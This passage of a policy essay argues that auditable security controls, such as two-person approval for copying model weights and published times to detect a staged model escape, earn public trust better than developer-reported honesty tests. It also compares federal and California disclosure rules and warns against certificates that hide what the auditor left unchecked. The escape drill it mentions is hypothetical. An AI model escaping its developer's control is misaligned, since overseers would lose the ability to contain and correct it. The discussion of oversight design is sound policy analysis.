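People who put security first have a good reply to the argument from trust. A claim that a model is honest usually rests on tests that the developer ran and reported itself, whereas a control such as requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights leaves records that a second auditor can check. Even if the developer paid the first auditor, she will find it harder to hide a missing approval than to describe a doubtful test of a model's character generously.

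Controls also let the public see when a company fails. If a regulator published how long staff took to notice an escape staged as a test, people wouldn't need to understand neural networks to know that 20 minutes is better than 11 days. A company that repeatedly did well would have earned some trust, and one that did badly could expect a fine. The public can't follow promises about a model's values as easily.

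This reply works only if somebody publishes the results. The June order set up a security review whose rules, findings and participants are mostly hidden, so Americans have little more to rely on than a developer's promise. The reply therefore supports California's disclosures better than it supports the federal review.

How people interpret a certificate also matters. The hygiene ratings that many cities publish for restaurants cover only the kitchen, which is fine because diners can judge the food themselves. Someone refused a loan by an AI system usually can't judge whether the decision was fair, so she might take a security certificate as a sign that it was. Any certificate should state prominently what the auditor didn't check.
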